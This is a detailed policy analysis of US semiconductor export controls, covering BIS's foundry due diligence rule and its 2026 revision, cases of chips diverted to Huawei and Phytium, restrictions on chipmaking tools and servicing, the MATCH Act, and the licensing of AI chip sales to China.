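In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave foundries a rough check. If a design had more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory, the foundry had to investigate before going ahead, whatever the customer claimed. That limit was too high. Nvidia's L4 falls in the strictest paragraph of 3A090 but has about 36 billion transistors and uses ordinary graphics memory. A customer could also order a die just under the limit and hire a packaging company to build it into a more powerful product.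 The present system dates from BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), usually called the foundry due diligence rule.

### The presumption and how a foundry rebuts it

Since January 2025, a foundry has had to presume that a logic chip is a restricted data-centre accelerator if it is made with a process of 16/14 nm or below, or has the non-planar transistors typical of those processes. BIS based the presumption on the process because a foundry always knows which one it is using. The presumption therefore also covers phone processors, laptop chips and the computers in self-driving cars. It binds only the foundry and the company that packages the chip. A phone maker exporting the finished phone classifies it in the usual way.

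A foundry that cannot rebut the presumption can still export the chip, but it must treat the chip as a 3A090.a item and get a licence wherever such an item would need one. It can rebut the presumption based on either who designed the chip or how many transistors the finished product contains.

BIS maintains a list of approved designers, which started with 33 companies, including Nvidia, Apple, Qualcomm, MediaTek and Tesla. A foundry can accept a data sheet from any of them as showing that a chip is below the 3A090.a limits. This applies even to Apple's largest laptop processors, which have far more transistors than many accelerators. The list also includes Boeing, Raytheon, BAE Systems and L3Harris, so military use does not make an order suspicious in itself. Other companies can apply unless they or their ultimate parent has headquarters in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country. A committee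 of US agencies reviews the applicant's ownership, compliance record and ability to prevent diversion, and the applicant must agree to inspections by US officials.

Designers that have not been vetted this way can still be "authorised" if they have headquarters in Taiwan or in one of two groups of countries that mostly belong to the international export-control arrangements or are close US partners. They must also have no parent in Macau or a D:5 country, and must agree to give the foundry information for the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). An authorised designer's data sheet is treated the same as an approved one's. BIS meant this to be temporary. Its *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the cut-off from 13 April to 31 December 2026. After that date, only a designer that has applied for approval will be authorised,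 and only for 180 days from its application.

For everyone else, the 2025 rule relied on a transistor count. The foundry multiplies the area of the die by the number of transistors that the process can fit into a square millimetre:

**Approximate transistor count = transistor density of the process × die area**

The formula usually overestimates the transistor count, because no real design reaches the process's maximum density throughout. Nvidia's A100 has a die of 826 mm² on TSMC's 7 nm process, which can fit about 91 million transistors into a square millimetre. Multiplying the two gives 75 billion transistors, but the chip has 54 billion. A chip that passes on the formula is therefore safely below the limit. In a close case, the foundry can use standard design software to estimate the count from the layout file.

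The total transistor count of all advanced logic dies in a package must be below 30 billion, so splitting an accelerator into two dies in the same package does not lower the count. For packages without high-bandwidth memory, the limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029. The text gives no figure for 2028. The increase to 40 billion looks generous, since a chip like the L4 could then meet the transistor limit while still exceeding the performance limits.

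BIS requires the foundry or an approved packaging company, rather than the customer, to attest to the transistor count of the finished package. The foundry can do so if it packages the chip itself outside Macau and the D:5 countries. Otherwise the attestation must come from one of 24 approved packaging companies, such as Amkor, ASE and Samsung.

The Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Public Comment on January 16 IFR* (2025) pointed out that the foundry needs the packager's attestation before it ships the wafers, when the packager has not yet built the package and can attest only to the plan. The association also asked whether the transistor count includes "dummy" transistors, which do no calculation but keep the wafer surface even during manufacture. It requested exemptions for chips with fewer than 10 billion transistors and for shared wafers used to make small batches of prototypes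 from several designs. These requests are reasonable, provided that BIS also limits the fast connections that let several small dies work as one. The association itself suggested such a condition for the 10-billion exemption.

Foundries report to BIS every quarter on the restricted or presumed-restricted chips they make for authorised designers. Each report lists the designer, its contact person, the products and the number sold. It also includes a vetting form with 21 yes-or-no questions, and the foundry must resolve any "yes" before it goes ahead. Sales to approved designers are exempt. BIS put this duty on foundries because very few companies can make such chips, while many design or package them.

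### The November 2026 revision

In 2025, a Chinese chip designer could not be approved or authorised, but under this rule, at least, a foundry in Taiwan could still make an advanced chip for it if the finished package had fewer than 30 billion transistors. The same was true of a company in Singapore with an undisclosed Chinese owner.

On 19 November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed that route for designers in certain places. According to a Korean trade report, *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026), a designer can no longer rely on a count by the foundry or an approved packager if the designer or its ultimate parent is in Country Groups D:1, D:4 or D:5, or in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. The change is meant to stop Chinese investors from setting up front companies in South-East Asia, dividing an AI chip into pieces below the limit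 and having a Korean or Taiwanese foundry make them. BIS says the change gives the government oversight of companies that use advanced factories in third countries.

| Designer | Ways to rebut the presumption from January 2025 | Since 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| On the approved list | Its own data sheet | Unchanged |
| German or Taiwanese company with no Chinese parent | Its own data sheet, with quarterly reports, or a transistor count | Unchanged, but it must apply for approval to keep using its data sheet after 2026 |
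| Singaporean company with no Chinese parent | A transistor count, or approval by BIS | Approval by BIS |
| Chinese company, or one with a Chinese parent | A transistor count | None, so the foundry needs a licence |

The last row is a large change. A Chinese designer of phone chips has no obvious way to show that its 5 nm processor is harmless, even if the chip has half the permitted number of transistors. 이 notes that the designers who used the transistor count were mainly small and medium firms without approved status, so smaller firms in the five added countries will also be affected. Oddly, the packagers that BIS approved in 2025 include KESM of Malaysia and HT Micron of Brazil, two countries whose designers now cannot use a packager's count.

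### One order, from enquiry to decision

Suppose a two-year-old company in Singapore, which the foundry has never dealt with, wants to order 5,000 wafers of a 7 nm chip measuring 600 mm². It describes the chip as a processor for network switches. Each wafer fits about 90 of these chips, so the order would produce about 450,000 before subtracting defective ones. The company wants the foundry to send the finished wafers to a packaging firm in Malaysia.

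| Decision | Answer for this order | Warning signs |
|---|---|---|
| Is it a logic chip at 16/14 nm or below? | Yes, so the presumption applies | None yet, since a phone chip gets the same answer |
| Is the designer approved? | No | It claims to belong to an approved group but has no proof |
| Is it authorised? | No, because Singapore is not in an eligible country group | Its ultimate owner is in China, or its lead engineers also work for a company on a US restricted list |
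| Can a transistor count clear it? | Not since November 2026, because the designer is in Singapore | It offers to move its headquarters, or to redesign the chip to fall just below a limit |
| What would the count have been? | 54.6 billion by the formula, and perhaps 40 billion from the layout, against a limit of 30 billion | The layout has connections for high-bandwidth memory or for a second identical die |
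| Do the company's answers make sense? | The foundry must find out | It has 12 employees, pays above the market price, sends money through a third country or gives a freight company as the final destination |
| What happens next? | The foundry applies for a licence, waits for the designer to win approval or turns the order down | The customer withdraws when the foundry asks who will buy the chips |

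A real designer of network switches might well want a chip this large, so the size alone proves nothing. But a company with 12 employees would have to explain how it expects to sell 450,000 of them.

Under the original rule, small changes to the order would have affected whether it cleared. With a 300 mm² die, the formula gives 27.3 billion transistors, and a foundry could have cleared the order in 2025 if it or an approved packager put one die in each package. With two dies per package, the total returns to 54.6 billion and the order fails. The foundry would have relied on the packager to report the number of dies honestly, so BIS insisted on companies it had vetted.

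The rule is much looser for a designer headquartered in Munich. Until the end of 2026, the same 600 mm² chip can pass on the designer's own data sheet, even though it has far more than 30 billion transistors. The foundry still has to fill in the vetting form and report the sale, and it must not ignore obvious signs that the data sheet is false. But if a Chinese buyer secretly controls the Munich company, the most informative physical check is not formally part of the decision. So the rule is probably weakest where it relies on the foundry to know who owns its customers.

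### How TSMC made dies for Huawei's accelerators

Huawei designs the Ascend series, China's best-known alternative to Nvidia's accelerators. TSMC made the first Ascend 910 but says it has supplied nothing to Huawei since September 2020. That month, the foreign direct product rule began to cover chips made for Huawei, whatever their performance.

In October 2024 the Canadian firm TechInsights took apart a newer model, the Ascend 910B, and found a die made by TSMC. TechInsights told TSMC, which alerted the US government. Reuters then reported that the die matched one TSMC had made for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer affiliated with Bitmain, a maker of bitcoin-mining machines. TSMC stopped shipping to Sophgo. Sophgo denied having any direct or indirect business with Huawei and said it had given TSMC a report to prove it.

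In March 2025 Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, wrote that government officials had told him Huawei already had more than two million Ascend dies from TSMC. The following month Lennart Heim, a researcher at RAND, gave Reuters an estimate of almost three million. Neither figure comes from published shipping records. Huawei's later 910C model uses two such dies, so two million would make at most a million accelerators. Huawei could also use the dies while it waited for SMIC to increase production.

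The Commerce Department responded in November 2024 by ordering TSMC to stop supplying certain AI chips at 7 nm and below to Chinese customers. In January 2025 BIS issued the foundry rule and, in a related measure, added 14 organisations in China and two in Singapore to the Entity List, including Sophgo. The Commerce Department also investigated TSMC, and Reuters reported in April 2025 that the company could face a penalty of $1 billion or more. The law allows a fine of up to twice the value of the transactions, so a penalty of that size implies at least $500 million worth of dies. TSMC said it obeyed the law and was cooperating. By the end of 2025 the department had not announced a charge or a settlement.

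The foundry rule would have caught this order if TSMC had applied it. Published estimates put the 910B's die at about 665 mm². At 7 nm the formula gives roughly 60 billion transistors, twice the limit, and Sophgo could not have been an authorised designer because it was Chinese. Even under the weaker check from 2023, TSMC should have questioned the order, because the 910B uses high-bandwidth memory. TSMC was also unusually well placed to notice a problem, because it had made Huawei's previous design in the same series. Heim told Reuters that TSMC should not have made such a chip for a company headquartered in China, given the risk that the chip would reach a restricted organisation such as Huawei.

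In its next attempt, Huawei might instead use an intermediary outside China to order smaller dies. There is some evidence that the problem went beyond Sophgo. In January 2025 the South China Morning Post reported that TSMC had cut off PowerAIR, a Singaporean company, over a possible breach of export controls involving Huawei. The 2026 restrictions on designers in Singapore and its neighbours make more sense as a response to the PowerAIR case than to Sophgo's, because the location of Sophgo's headquarters was never in doubt.

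### How TSMC's processors reached a hypersonic weapons laboratory

Phytium, a company in Tianjin, designs general-purpose server processors. In April 2021 the Washington Post reported that Phytium chips were running a supercomputer at the China Aerodynamics Research and Development Center, a military research institute in Sichuan. Former US officials and Western analysts cited by the newspaper said the computer simulated the heat and drag on hypersonic vehicles, which fly through the atmosphere at more than five times the speed of sound. Phytium had designed its processors with American software, and TSMC had made them in Taiwan.

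The United States had put Phytium's customer, the research centre, on the Entity List in 1999. But TSMC's customer was Phytium, which was not on the list, presented itself as a commercial company and did not advertise its links with military research. TSMC said that it obeyed the export rules and was not aware of having made any product for the military use described.

BIS added Phytium and six other Chinese supercomputing organisations to the Entity List the day after the report, and TSMC reportedly stopped taking new orders from Phytium. But an ordinary listing covers goods made abroad only if they contain enough American content, and a Taiwanese chip made with American tools may contain very little. In October 2022 BIS extended the controls to such chips by applying a version of the foreign direct product rule to Phytium and other listed supercomputing organisations.

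A performance threshold would not have helped. One of Phytium's main server processors in those years was the FT-2000+/64, which TSMC made at 16 nm. Its peak speed was about 0.59 trillion 64-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of about 38. The lowest limit in 3A090 is 1,600. Simulating airflow takes many ordinary processors working together at high numerical precision, and each scores very low on TPP.

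It would also have passed on transistor count. TSMC's 16 nm process fits about 29 million transitors into a square millimetre, so even a single-die chip of the maximum size, 858 mm², has only about 25 billion, which is below the 30 billion limit.

Under the November 2026 revision, a foundry would need a licence for a similar order simply because the designer is Chinese and the process is 16 nm. BIS could then ask who buys the processors. If the same designer chose a 28 nm process, the foundry rule would not apply, and the order would be stopped only if the foundry or BIS already knew about the customer.

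### What a foundry can see in a layout

TSMC argued in its annual report for 2024 that its place in the supply chain limits what it can know about who uses the products that contain its chips, and how. Foundries say they see a chip's layout but not its purpose. BIS accepts part of this argument. It acknowledged in the 2025 rule that a contract may forbid a foundry to analyse a customer's confidential design file, and that performance is hard to judge from the file in any case.

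A foundry can recognise a probable accelerator without calculating its performance. It must know a die's area to make it, and can use that area to estimate the number of transistors within seconds. High-bandwidth memory is also hard to hide. A typical stack connects to the processor through 1,024 data lines, so the processor needs a wide, dense block of contacts along its edge, which phone chips lack. The pattern of these contacts matches the memory maker's product. An accelerator also contains large numbers of identical arithmetic units and usually needs advanced packaging, which the foundry may provide itself. A few other chips, including certain network switches and scientific processors, share some of these features, so the foundry would need to ask questions before refusing an order.

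The objection is therefore a poor defence in the Sophgo case, where the die size, the memory connections and the Chinese customer were all warning signs. It is a good defence in the Phytium case, because a server processor that simulates a hypersonic vehicle is identical to one that runs a bank's database, and TSMC could not have learned the chip's use by inspecting its layout. Only information about Phytium's customers could have revealed that use, and the US government was better able to collect it than a foundry was.

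### Why the method does not reach ordinary missile parts

The mature-node electronics in a missile are outside the foundry rule by definition, and many of the parts are not logic chips at all.

BIS could extend the presumption to older processes, but it would gain little, because transistor counts cannot distinguish a drone's microcontroller from the identical part in a washing machine. The designers' orders are also usually legitimate. Texas Instruments, Analog Devices, Infineon and NXP all make ordinary parts of the kind that investigators recover from weapons, and all four are on BIS's list of approved designers. The diversion happens months or years after the order, when a distributor sells a reel of chips to a trading company.

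The rule covers some parts of a modern drone but still allows them. The presumption applies to the Jetson Orin's 8 nm processor, but Nvidia is an approved designer and can truthfully state that the chip is below the 3A090.a limits. The same is true of AMD's newest programmable logic chips, as long as they stay under the performance threshold.

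## Restricting manufacturing tools that serve both old and new chip processes

Foundry screening does not cover chips that China makes for itself. SMIC can manufacture an accelerator for Huawei without asking BIS, so the United States tries to limit what SMIC can make by restricting the machines in its factories. In *Protecting the Foundation*, McGuire (2025), a former White House official who worked on the controls, testified that five companies together hold 80 to 85% of the world market for these machines: Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research in the United States, ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan. Such machines also make up 70 to 80% of the capital cost of an advanced factory.

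Chipmaking tools are easier to control than chips because few companies make them, they are expensive, and they need a lot of vendor support. But many of them work for both old and new processes, which complicates controls. A deposition or etching machine, for example, follows whatever recipe the factory loads. BIS lists many of these tools under ECCNs 3B993 and 3B994 but restricts them only for certain Chinese factories, so a seller has to know what the customer will do with the machine for the next ten or twenty years.

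### How an older machine prints finer features

The finest pattern that a lithography machine, or scanner, can print in one exposure follows from a simple formula:

**Half-pitch = k₁ × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture**

The half-pitch is half the distance from one line to the next. The numerical aperture describes how wide a cone of light the lens can focus, and k₁ is a factor that engineers can reduce with optical techniques, but not below 0.25. The best deep-ultraviolet (DUV) scanners, called immersion scanners, use 193 nm light and keep a film of water between lens and wafer, which raises the numerical aperture to 1.35. With a k₁ of 0.28, the half-pitch is 40 nm, so the lines repeat every 80 nm. The finest wiring in a 7 nm process repeats about every 40 nm. Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which use 13.5 nm light, can print that wiring in one pass, but no Chinese factory has been able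 to buy one.

Multiple patterning lets an immersion scanner achieve the same result in several passes. In the simplest version, the scanner prints every second line, an etching machine cuts those lines into the layer below, and the scanner then prints the missing lines in the gaps. The second exposure must be aligned to within a few nanometres. Another version needs less precise alignment. The factory prints one set of lines, coats them with a thin film, etches away the film except on the sides of the lines, and removes the original lines. Each printed line leaves two thinner ones, and a second round makes four. This shifts much of the work from the scanner to deposition and etching machines, so a control on lithography alone leaves much of the process unrestricted.

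The technique works, as TSMC showed with its first 7 nm process, which it used for Nvidia's A100 and which had no EUV steps. But a layer that needs four exposures takes four times as much scanner time as a layer that needs one, and every added step can ruin the chip. If each of 20 extra steps spoils 1% of the chips, the factory loses 18% of them, and at 2% it loses a third.

Large chips suffer most. A common approximation is:

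**Yield = e^(−defect density × die area)**

With 0.14 fatal defects per square centimetre, 86% of phone processors measuring 107 mm² work, compared with 39% of accelerator dies measuring 665 mm². A factory with this defect rate could comfortably supply phone processors while throwing away most of its accelerators.

### The wafer bridge in Shanghai

BIS put SMIC on the Entity List in 2020, and in October 2022 it barred American tools of any kind from Chinese factories that make advanced chips. *Fab Whack-A-Mole* (Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala, 2024), a report from the research firm SemiAnalysis on how SMIC and Huawei were getting round these rules, describes two SMIC factories joined by a bridge, through which an automated overhead track can carry wafers. One is on the Entity List and works on advanced logic. The other was free to import dual-use tools on the claim that it ran only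 older processes. According to Patel and colleagues, the two share a continuous cleanroom and are effectively one factory for production purposes.

The buildings, the bridge between them and their different legal treatment are observable facts. Engineers have also found SMIC's 7 nm-class chips by taking apart Huawei products. Patel and colleagues infer that half-finished advanced wafers cross the bridge to be processed on the neighbouring factory's machines. They support this mainly by asking whether the reader really believes the two factories share nothing, and they give no wafer records, equipment logs or testimony from anyone who worked there.

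The inference is still reasonable, because a wafer track has no purpose except to move wafers. Chip companies elsewhere link their buildings so that one can use another's spare capacity, but doing so in Shanghai would break the rules. Outsiders don't know which wafers cross, in which direction, or for which steps. SMIC's production software presumably records every machine that each batch passes through, which would settle the question. The toolmakers also have part of the answer, because their machines send operating data to support staff, but Patel and colleagues write that Chinese security law prevents American companies from sharing it abroad.

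Exporters cannot rule out shared use, which is a problem for a rule that depends on what they know. In December 2024 BIS made a physical connection to an advanced factory one of its official warning signs, which a seller must resolve before shipping. This covers buildings joined by a bridge, but a customer can also take delivery at a warehouse and move the tool by lorry later. In Shenzhen, Pengjin, an unlisted start-up that makes gallium nitride chips, was building its cleanroom across the street from PXW, a listed maker of advanced logic that belongs to the same network around Huawei.

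### Where to draw the line

Governments have tried or proposed five ways to separate the permitted sale from the forbidden one.

| Line drawn by | What the seller has to check | Main way round it |
|---|---|---|
| Tool specification | The data sheet | Multiple patterning on a machine just outside the limit |
| What the building produces | The customer's process | A neighbouring building, or a later change of use |
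| Company | A list of names | A new or unlisted affiliate |
| Whole country | The destination | A supplier in a country without the same rule |
| Parts and servicing | The location of the installed machine | Local engineers and unauthorised parts |

A rule based on a machine's specifications is the easiest to apply. For immersion scanners, the country-wide limit is an overlay of 1.50 nm. Overlay is how accurately the machine lines up one exposure with another, and the rule uses it because multiple patterning needs good alignment. The limit covers ASML's NXT:2000i, at about 1.4 nm, but not the older NXT:1980Di, at about 1.6 nm, which can also make 7 nm chips. Sales of the 1980Di to some customers need a licence, but Chinese factories have kept buying immersion scanners in large numbers. McGuire gives 90 for 2024, or 70% of ASML's worldwide total, compared with 15 to 20 a year in 2021 and 2022.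 A stricter limit would help, but no limit can separate scanners for 28 nm chips from scanners for 7 nm chips, because both processes use immersion.

A rule based on what a factory makes spares factories that make only older chips, but it relies on the factory's own description of its process, which can change after the machine arrives. The definition of an advanced process also leaves room for interpretation. The memory maker CXMT fell under the original 2022 controls, but BIS changed its method of calculating half-pitch in 2023, and CXMT began calling its 17 or 18.5 nm process 19 nm. Patel and colleagues report that the company escaped the restriction this way without altering the process.

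BIS can also restrict companies by name, which lets it act on intelligence that sellers don't have. But listing a company takes longer than setting up a new one. McGuire says that GTX Semiconductor exists only to get around its parent's listing, and that BIS has listed some SMIC subsidiaries on easier terms than SMIC itself. The affiliates rule that BIS suspended in November 2025 would have covered many of these subsidiaries automatically. McGuire also reports that five Chinese factories now under comprehensive US controls were among the top 30 customers of every major toolmaker between 2022 and 2024. However, BIS restricted some of them only towards the end of that period, which makes this weaker evidence that the controls failed.

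Douglas Fuller, a political economist who studies China's chip industry, criticises this arrangement in *Tech War or Phony War?* (2024). In his view, the controls have been loose enough for Chinese factories to keep buying the foreign equipment they need, while the threat of further controls gives them a strong reason to help Chinese toolmakers. Huawei's spending fits that description. Patel and colleagues estimated that Huawei's network of factories would spend $7.3 billion on foreign tools in 2024, up from almost nothing in 2022, and that more than half of the equipment came from American companies.

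McGuire proposes restricting tool exports to all of China. The controls would cover either the node-agnostic tools that BIS already lists or every tool that can process 300 mm wafers, the only size advanced factories use. Regulators would then not need to know what happens inside a particular factory, and a machine that never entered China could not be diverted within it. This is the most convincing part of his testimony, because rules that rely on finer distinctions have worked badly.

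Restricting these tools would also hit many factories that make chips for cars and appliances, which McGuire counts as a benefit. He cites a projection that China's share of mature chip production will rise from 34% in 2023 to 47% in 2027, and wants to slow that growth. Patel and colleagues, who are no less hawkish about AI chips, think it is too late to do so because China already has so much mature capacity and Chinese tools are good enough for the older processes.

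Even the broadest proposal would probably restrict the growth of AI chip production far more than the supply of missile parts. McGuire thinks a Chinese factory with only Chinese equipment could make chips at the 90 nm node, which is advanced enough for nearly all of a missile's voltage converters and many of its microcontrollers. Many of these parts also come from older lines that use 200 mm wafers, which a rule on 300 mm tools would not affect.

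### Parts and servicing

The remaining option is to restrict servicing of machines already in China, which a ban on new sales would not affect. American companies stopped servicing tools at advanced Chinese factories after BIS restricted the work of US persons there in 2022. Dutch and Japanese companies did not, and still have staff on site. According to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, resident engineers service the machines more or less continuously, calibrating them and replacing worn parts. McGuire believes China probably could not keep its DUV scanners running without ASML.

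ChinaTalk is more doubtful about the effect of withdrawing support for these tools. ASML and Tokyo Electron mostly hire their field engineers in China, and those engineers would remain if the companies left, and could ask for higher pay. Parts would be harder to replace than engineers. A scanner's laser wears out, and the usual suppliers are Cymer, which ASML owns, and Japan's Gigaphoton. Beijing RSLaser might be able to supply a substitute, and there is already an active trade in unauthorised parts. Chinese toolmakers are at or near the level that advanced chips require in etching and deposition, but not in lithography, where a loss of support could do lasting damage.

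A pseudonymous engineer with 30 years in the field makes nearly the opposite objection. *Lithography War* (@lithos_graphein, 2026) estimates that China has about 350 immersion scanners in operation, worth over $25 billion, and argues that a servicing ban would let a Chinese toolmaker study them part by part. The toolmaker would gain even more from the stream of machine data, which ASML uses to improve its designs and which even the factories cannot see.

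China already has the scanners and could take one apart to learn how it works. A factory that did so would lose a working machine and risk its service contract, but a servicing ban would remove the second deterrent. How much Chinese engineers would learn is hard to judge from outside. Patel and colleagues report that Chinese factories already set up domestic tools next to foreign ones and run the same experiments on both, so some copying will happen anyway. A servicing ban looks like a way to reduce China's output over the next few years at some risk of creating a stronger competitor later. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much those years matter for AI, and most people arguing about scanners take a view on this without defending it.

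### Lost sales and foreign substitutes

One commercial argument toolmakers make against tighter rules is that they need Chinese revenue to pay for research. In 2024 the three large American companies sold more than $20 billion of tools to China, ASML more than $11.5 billion and Tokyo Electron more than $5.5 billion. These sales made up around 40% of each major supplier's revenue. Two Californian members of Congress warned the Commerce Department that year that some companies risked a "death spiral".

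Patel and colleagues call this absurd and show that the first two years under the controls were among the best the American toolmakers had ever had. This evidence is weaker than they think because, by their own account, the main reason for the good results was China, where customers were buying through gaps in the controls and stocking up before the gaps closed. The toolmakers might not do as well under stricter controls. The loss of a large customer is a better test. Lam Research lost its biggest Chinese buyer of flash memory tools in 2023 and had made up the business within about a year. ASML's experience since then also suggests that the loss is bearable, at least during an AI boom. China now provides only about a fifth of its revenue, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026).

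The second argument is that foreign competitors will make any sale American companies have to refuse. The ball-bearing grinders were sold to the Soviet Union on this reasoning, and for some tools it is correct. McGuire cites a congressional investigation which found that between 2022 and 2024, ASML and Tokyo Electron more than tripled their revenue from Chinese customers closed to American firms, while their total revenue from China grew by only 50%.

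How much foreign substitution matters varies by tool. For the simpler kinds of etching, Patel and colleagues expect the Shanghai company AMEC to take the market whatever the United States does, so they would let Western firms compete there while they can. Only Lam and Tokyo Electron make the cryogenic etching tools that the newest flash memory needs, and an American ban on Lam alone would give Tokyo Electron the Chinese market. Foreign substitution is therefore a good argument against acting alone but a weak one against a rule that covers all the suppliers, and there are few enough suppliers to make such a rule possible.

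### Bringing the allies into line

The United States could impose that rule itself. Since December 2024, its foreign direct product rule has covered foreign tools bound for advanced Chinese factories if they contain any American content or a chip made with American equipment. Practically every modern tool contains such a chip. Until then, Lam could ship a certain etching chamber to China from Malaysia but not from the United States. But BIS exempted 33 allied countries from the rule, including the Netherlands and Japan.

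McGuire would suspend the exemptions and restore them for each country that adopts equivalent controls, as Washington did with its export controls on Russia in 2022. He would apply the same condition to servicing. He would also extend the rule to Chinese toolmakers, which can still buy most components from Japan and other allies.

The MATCH Act, which members of both parties introduced in the House and the Senate in April 2026, follows much the same plan. According to the Office of Senator Ricketts (2026), it would direct the Commerce Department to identify "chokepoint" equipment that China cannot make itself, such as immersion scanners, and would ban its sale or servicing anywhere in a country of concern. It would also restrict every facility of CXMT, Hua Hong, Huawei, SMIC and YMTC. Allies would have 150 days to move towards matching rules before the American rules applied to their companies.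 According to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion*, legislators later softened the text on cryogenic etching but kept the limits on immersion scanners and the five named companies.

On 8 December 2026, the leaders of the armed services committees released the negotiated text of the annual defence bill, which includes three measures on chips. The Swedish news site Techkoll lists the MATCH Act as one of them in *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026). Shepardson and Freifeld (2026), in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, expected the House to vote on the defence bill within days, but it was not law as of 9 December. The day before the text was released, Senator Ruben Gallego had suggested that the MATCH Act was too broad and might have to wait until 2027.

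The Dutch government wants a much longer delay. Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the bill "extremely unwise", as People's Daily Online reported in *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026), and his trade minister planned to lobby against it in Washington in the week of the release. ASML also objects because it expects a ban to speed up Chinese toolmaking, according to 快科技's *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026).

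This kind of pressure failed in 1982, when the Reagan administration ordered American companies and their European subsidiaries to stop work on a Soviet gas pipeline. European governments told the companies to carry on, and the United States withdrew the order within months. ChinaTalk argues that the comparison is imperfect, because Washington has been negotiating over chip tools for years and because Europe saw the pipeline as a matter of energy security, whereas scanner sales are commercial. Still, enforcing the law would require a president willing to punish ASML, which the American chip industry cannot do without because no other company makes EUV machines.

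### What SMIC and Huawei can make

SMIC does not publish its 7 nm capacity or yields, and Huawei does not publish how many Ascend accelerators it makes. Most available figures are estimates and plans from 2025, so they are only forecasts for 2026.

SMIC as a whole ran at 93.7% of capacity in the second quarter of 2026, according to James (2026) in *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*. Its third-quarter revenue was a record $3.19 billion, with 90.8% from China. These figures mainly reflect mature chips. Ma reported in *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (2026) that even the AI-related orders the company mentioned were for parts such as power-management chips and controllers, which a data centre needs in addition to its accelerators.

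For advanced chips, the Financial Times reported in February 2025 that about 40% of Huawei's 910C accelerators came out usable, twice the rate of the year before. Gregory Allen reported in March that SMIC was aiming for 50,000 wafers a month at 7 nm by the end of that year. In June, the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Bloomberg reported in September that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of the 910C in 2026 and up to 1.6 million dies across the Ascend range. Some of the earlier Ascend output used dies that Huawei had obtained from TSMC, so Ascend sales don't reliably show how much SMIC can produce.

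These numbers are hard to reconcile. A 300 mm wafer holds about 80 dies of 665 mm². At a 40% yield, that gives 32 good dies, enough for 16 of the two-die 910C. Making 600,000 a year would take 37,500 wafers, or roughly 3,100 a month. That is about 6% of SMIC's target capacity, and only about 12% if the yield were half as good. Yet Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, describe that capacity as a more immediate constraint on China's AI chips than the ability to design them. The same lines also make tens of millions of Huawei phone processors, which partly explains the mismatch. SMIC may also have far less usable capacity than its target.

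A teardown of Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone processor showed a denser version of SMIC's 7 nm-class technology, but Lee (2026), in *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap*, reports that it still uses power much less efficiently than foreign rivals.

High-bandwidth memory may limit Huawei more than wafers do. Each of its 910C accelerators needs eight stacks. Huawei built up a stockpile, largely from Samsung, before BIS restricted these sales in December 2024. Any further supply has to be smuggled or made in China. SemiAnalysis estimated in September 2025 that CXMT could make about two million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 accelerators, which is well under half of Huawei's reported plan. CXMT has since started mass production on a newer memory process, as Ma reported in *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread* (2026), but the products it announced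 were the kind of chips used in phones. Huawei has moved up its next accelerator, the Ascend 960DT, to the first quarter of 2027 but has not said publicly how many it can build.

The memory shortage is partly a shortage of tools for making stacks of memory chips. A factory etches thousands of deep, narrow holes through each chip, fills them with metal and bonds the chips on top of one another. Makers of inertial sensors use the same deep-etching technique to carve the tiny moving parts that detect which way a missile is turning.

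## Deciding who may buy or rent AI chips

Chinese factories cannot yet make enough AI chips for Chinese AI companies. Those companies can buy foreign chips if BIS grants the seller a licence, or rent time on chips in another country's data centre. Until November 2026, US rules covered purchases far more thoroughly than rentals.

### From an order to a decision

An exporter with an order for accelerators goes through roughly the same steps as the officials who later review its application.

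1. Classify the item. Accelerators in 3A090, and servers that contain them, go on to the next steps. Edge modules and voltage converters usually need only the ordinary checks for restricted users and uses.
2. Identify the buyer and its ultimate parent, the company at the top of the chain of ownership. If either has its headquarters in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country, the exporter needs a licence wherever the chips are going.
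3. Check the destination. China and Russia need a licence, as do much of the Middle East and Central Asia and, since November, five more countries.
4. Check the use. Weapons and military intelligence have long been restricted uses. Renting large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies is a new one.
5. Apply for a licence or turn the order down.

BIS normally shares applications with the Defense, State and Energy departments, which can object. This kind of review is practical only because there are few applications. When BIS relaxed its policy on China in January 2026, it expected about 100 more applications a year, while a distributor of microcontrollers may handle more than 100 orders in a morning. BIS estimated that the paperwork for each application would take 29.7 minutes, which almost certainly does not include the time needed to find out who owns the buyer.

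### The January rule on sales to China

On 15 January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security moved some chip exports to China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. To qualify, a chip must be on sale in the United States and have a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. Nvidia's H200, with a TPP of 15,832 and a bandwidth of 4,800 GB/s, is well below both limits, but the newer B300 exceeds them.

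The exporter must also certify a number of things about the sale, some of which are much easier to check than others.

| Condition | What BIS can check it against |
|---|---|
| The chip is no faster than the application states | Tests by an independent American laboratory |
| Exports of the model to China and Macau are at most half of US shipments, measured in TPP | The maker's shipping records |
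| No American customer has to wait, and no foundry capacity moves away from American orders | The maker's account of what its factories would otherwise have produced |
| No military or weapons user will own the chips or use them remotely | The buyer's description of itself and its customers |
| The buyer has physical security and screens its own customers | The buyer's written procedures, or a visit |
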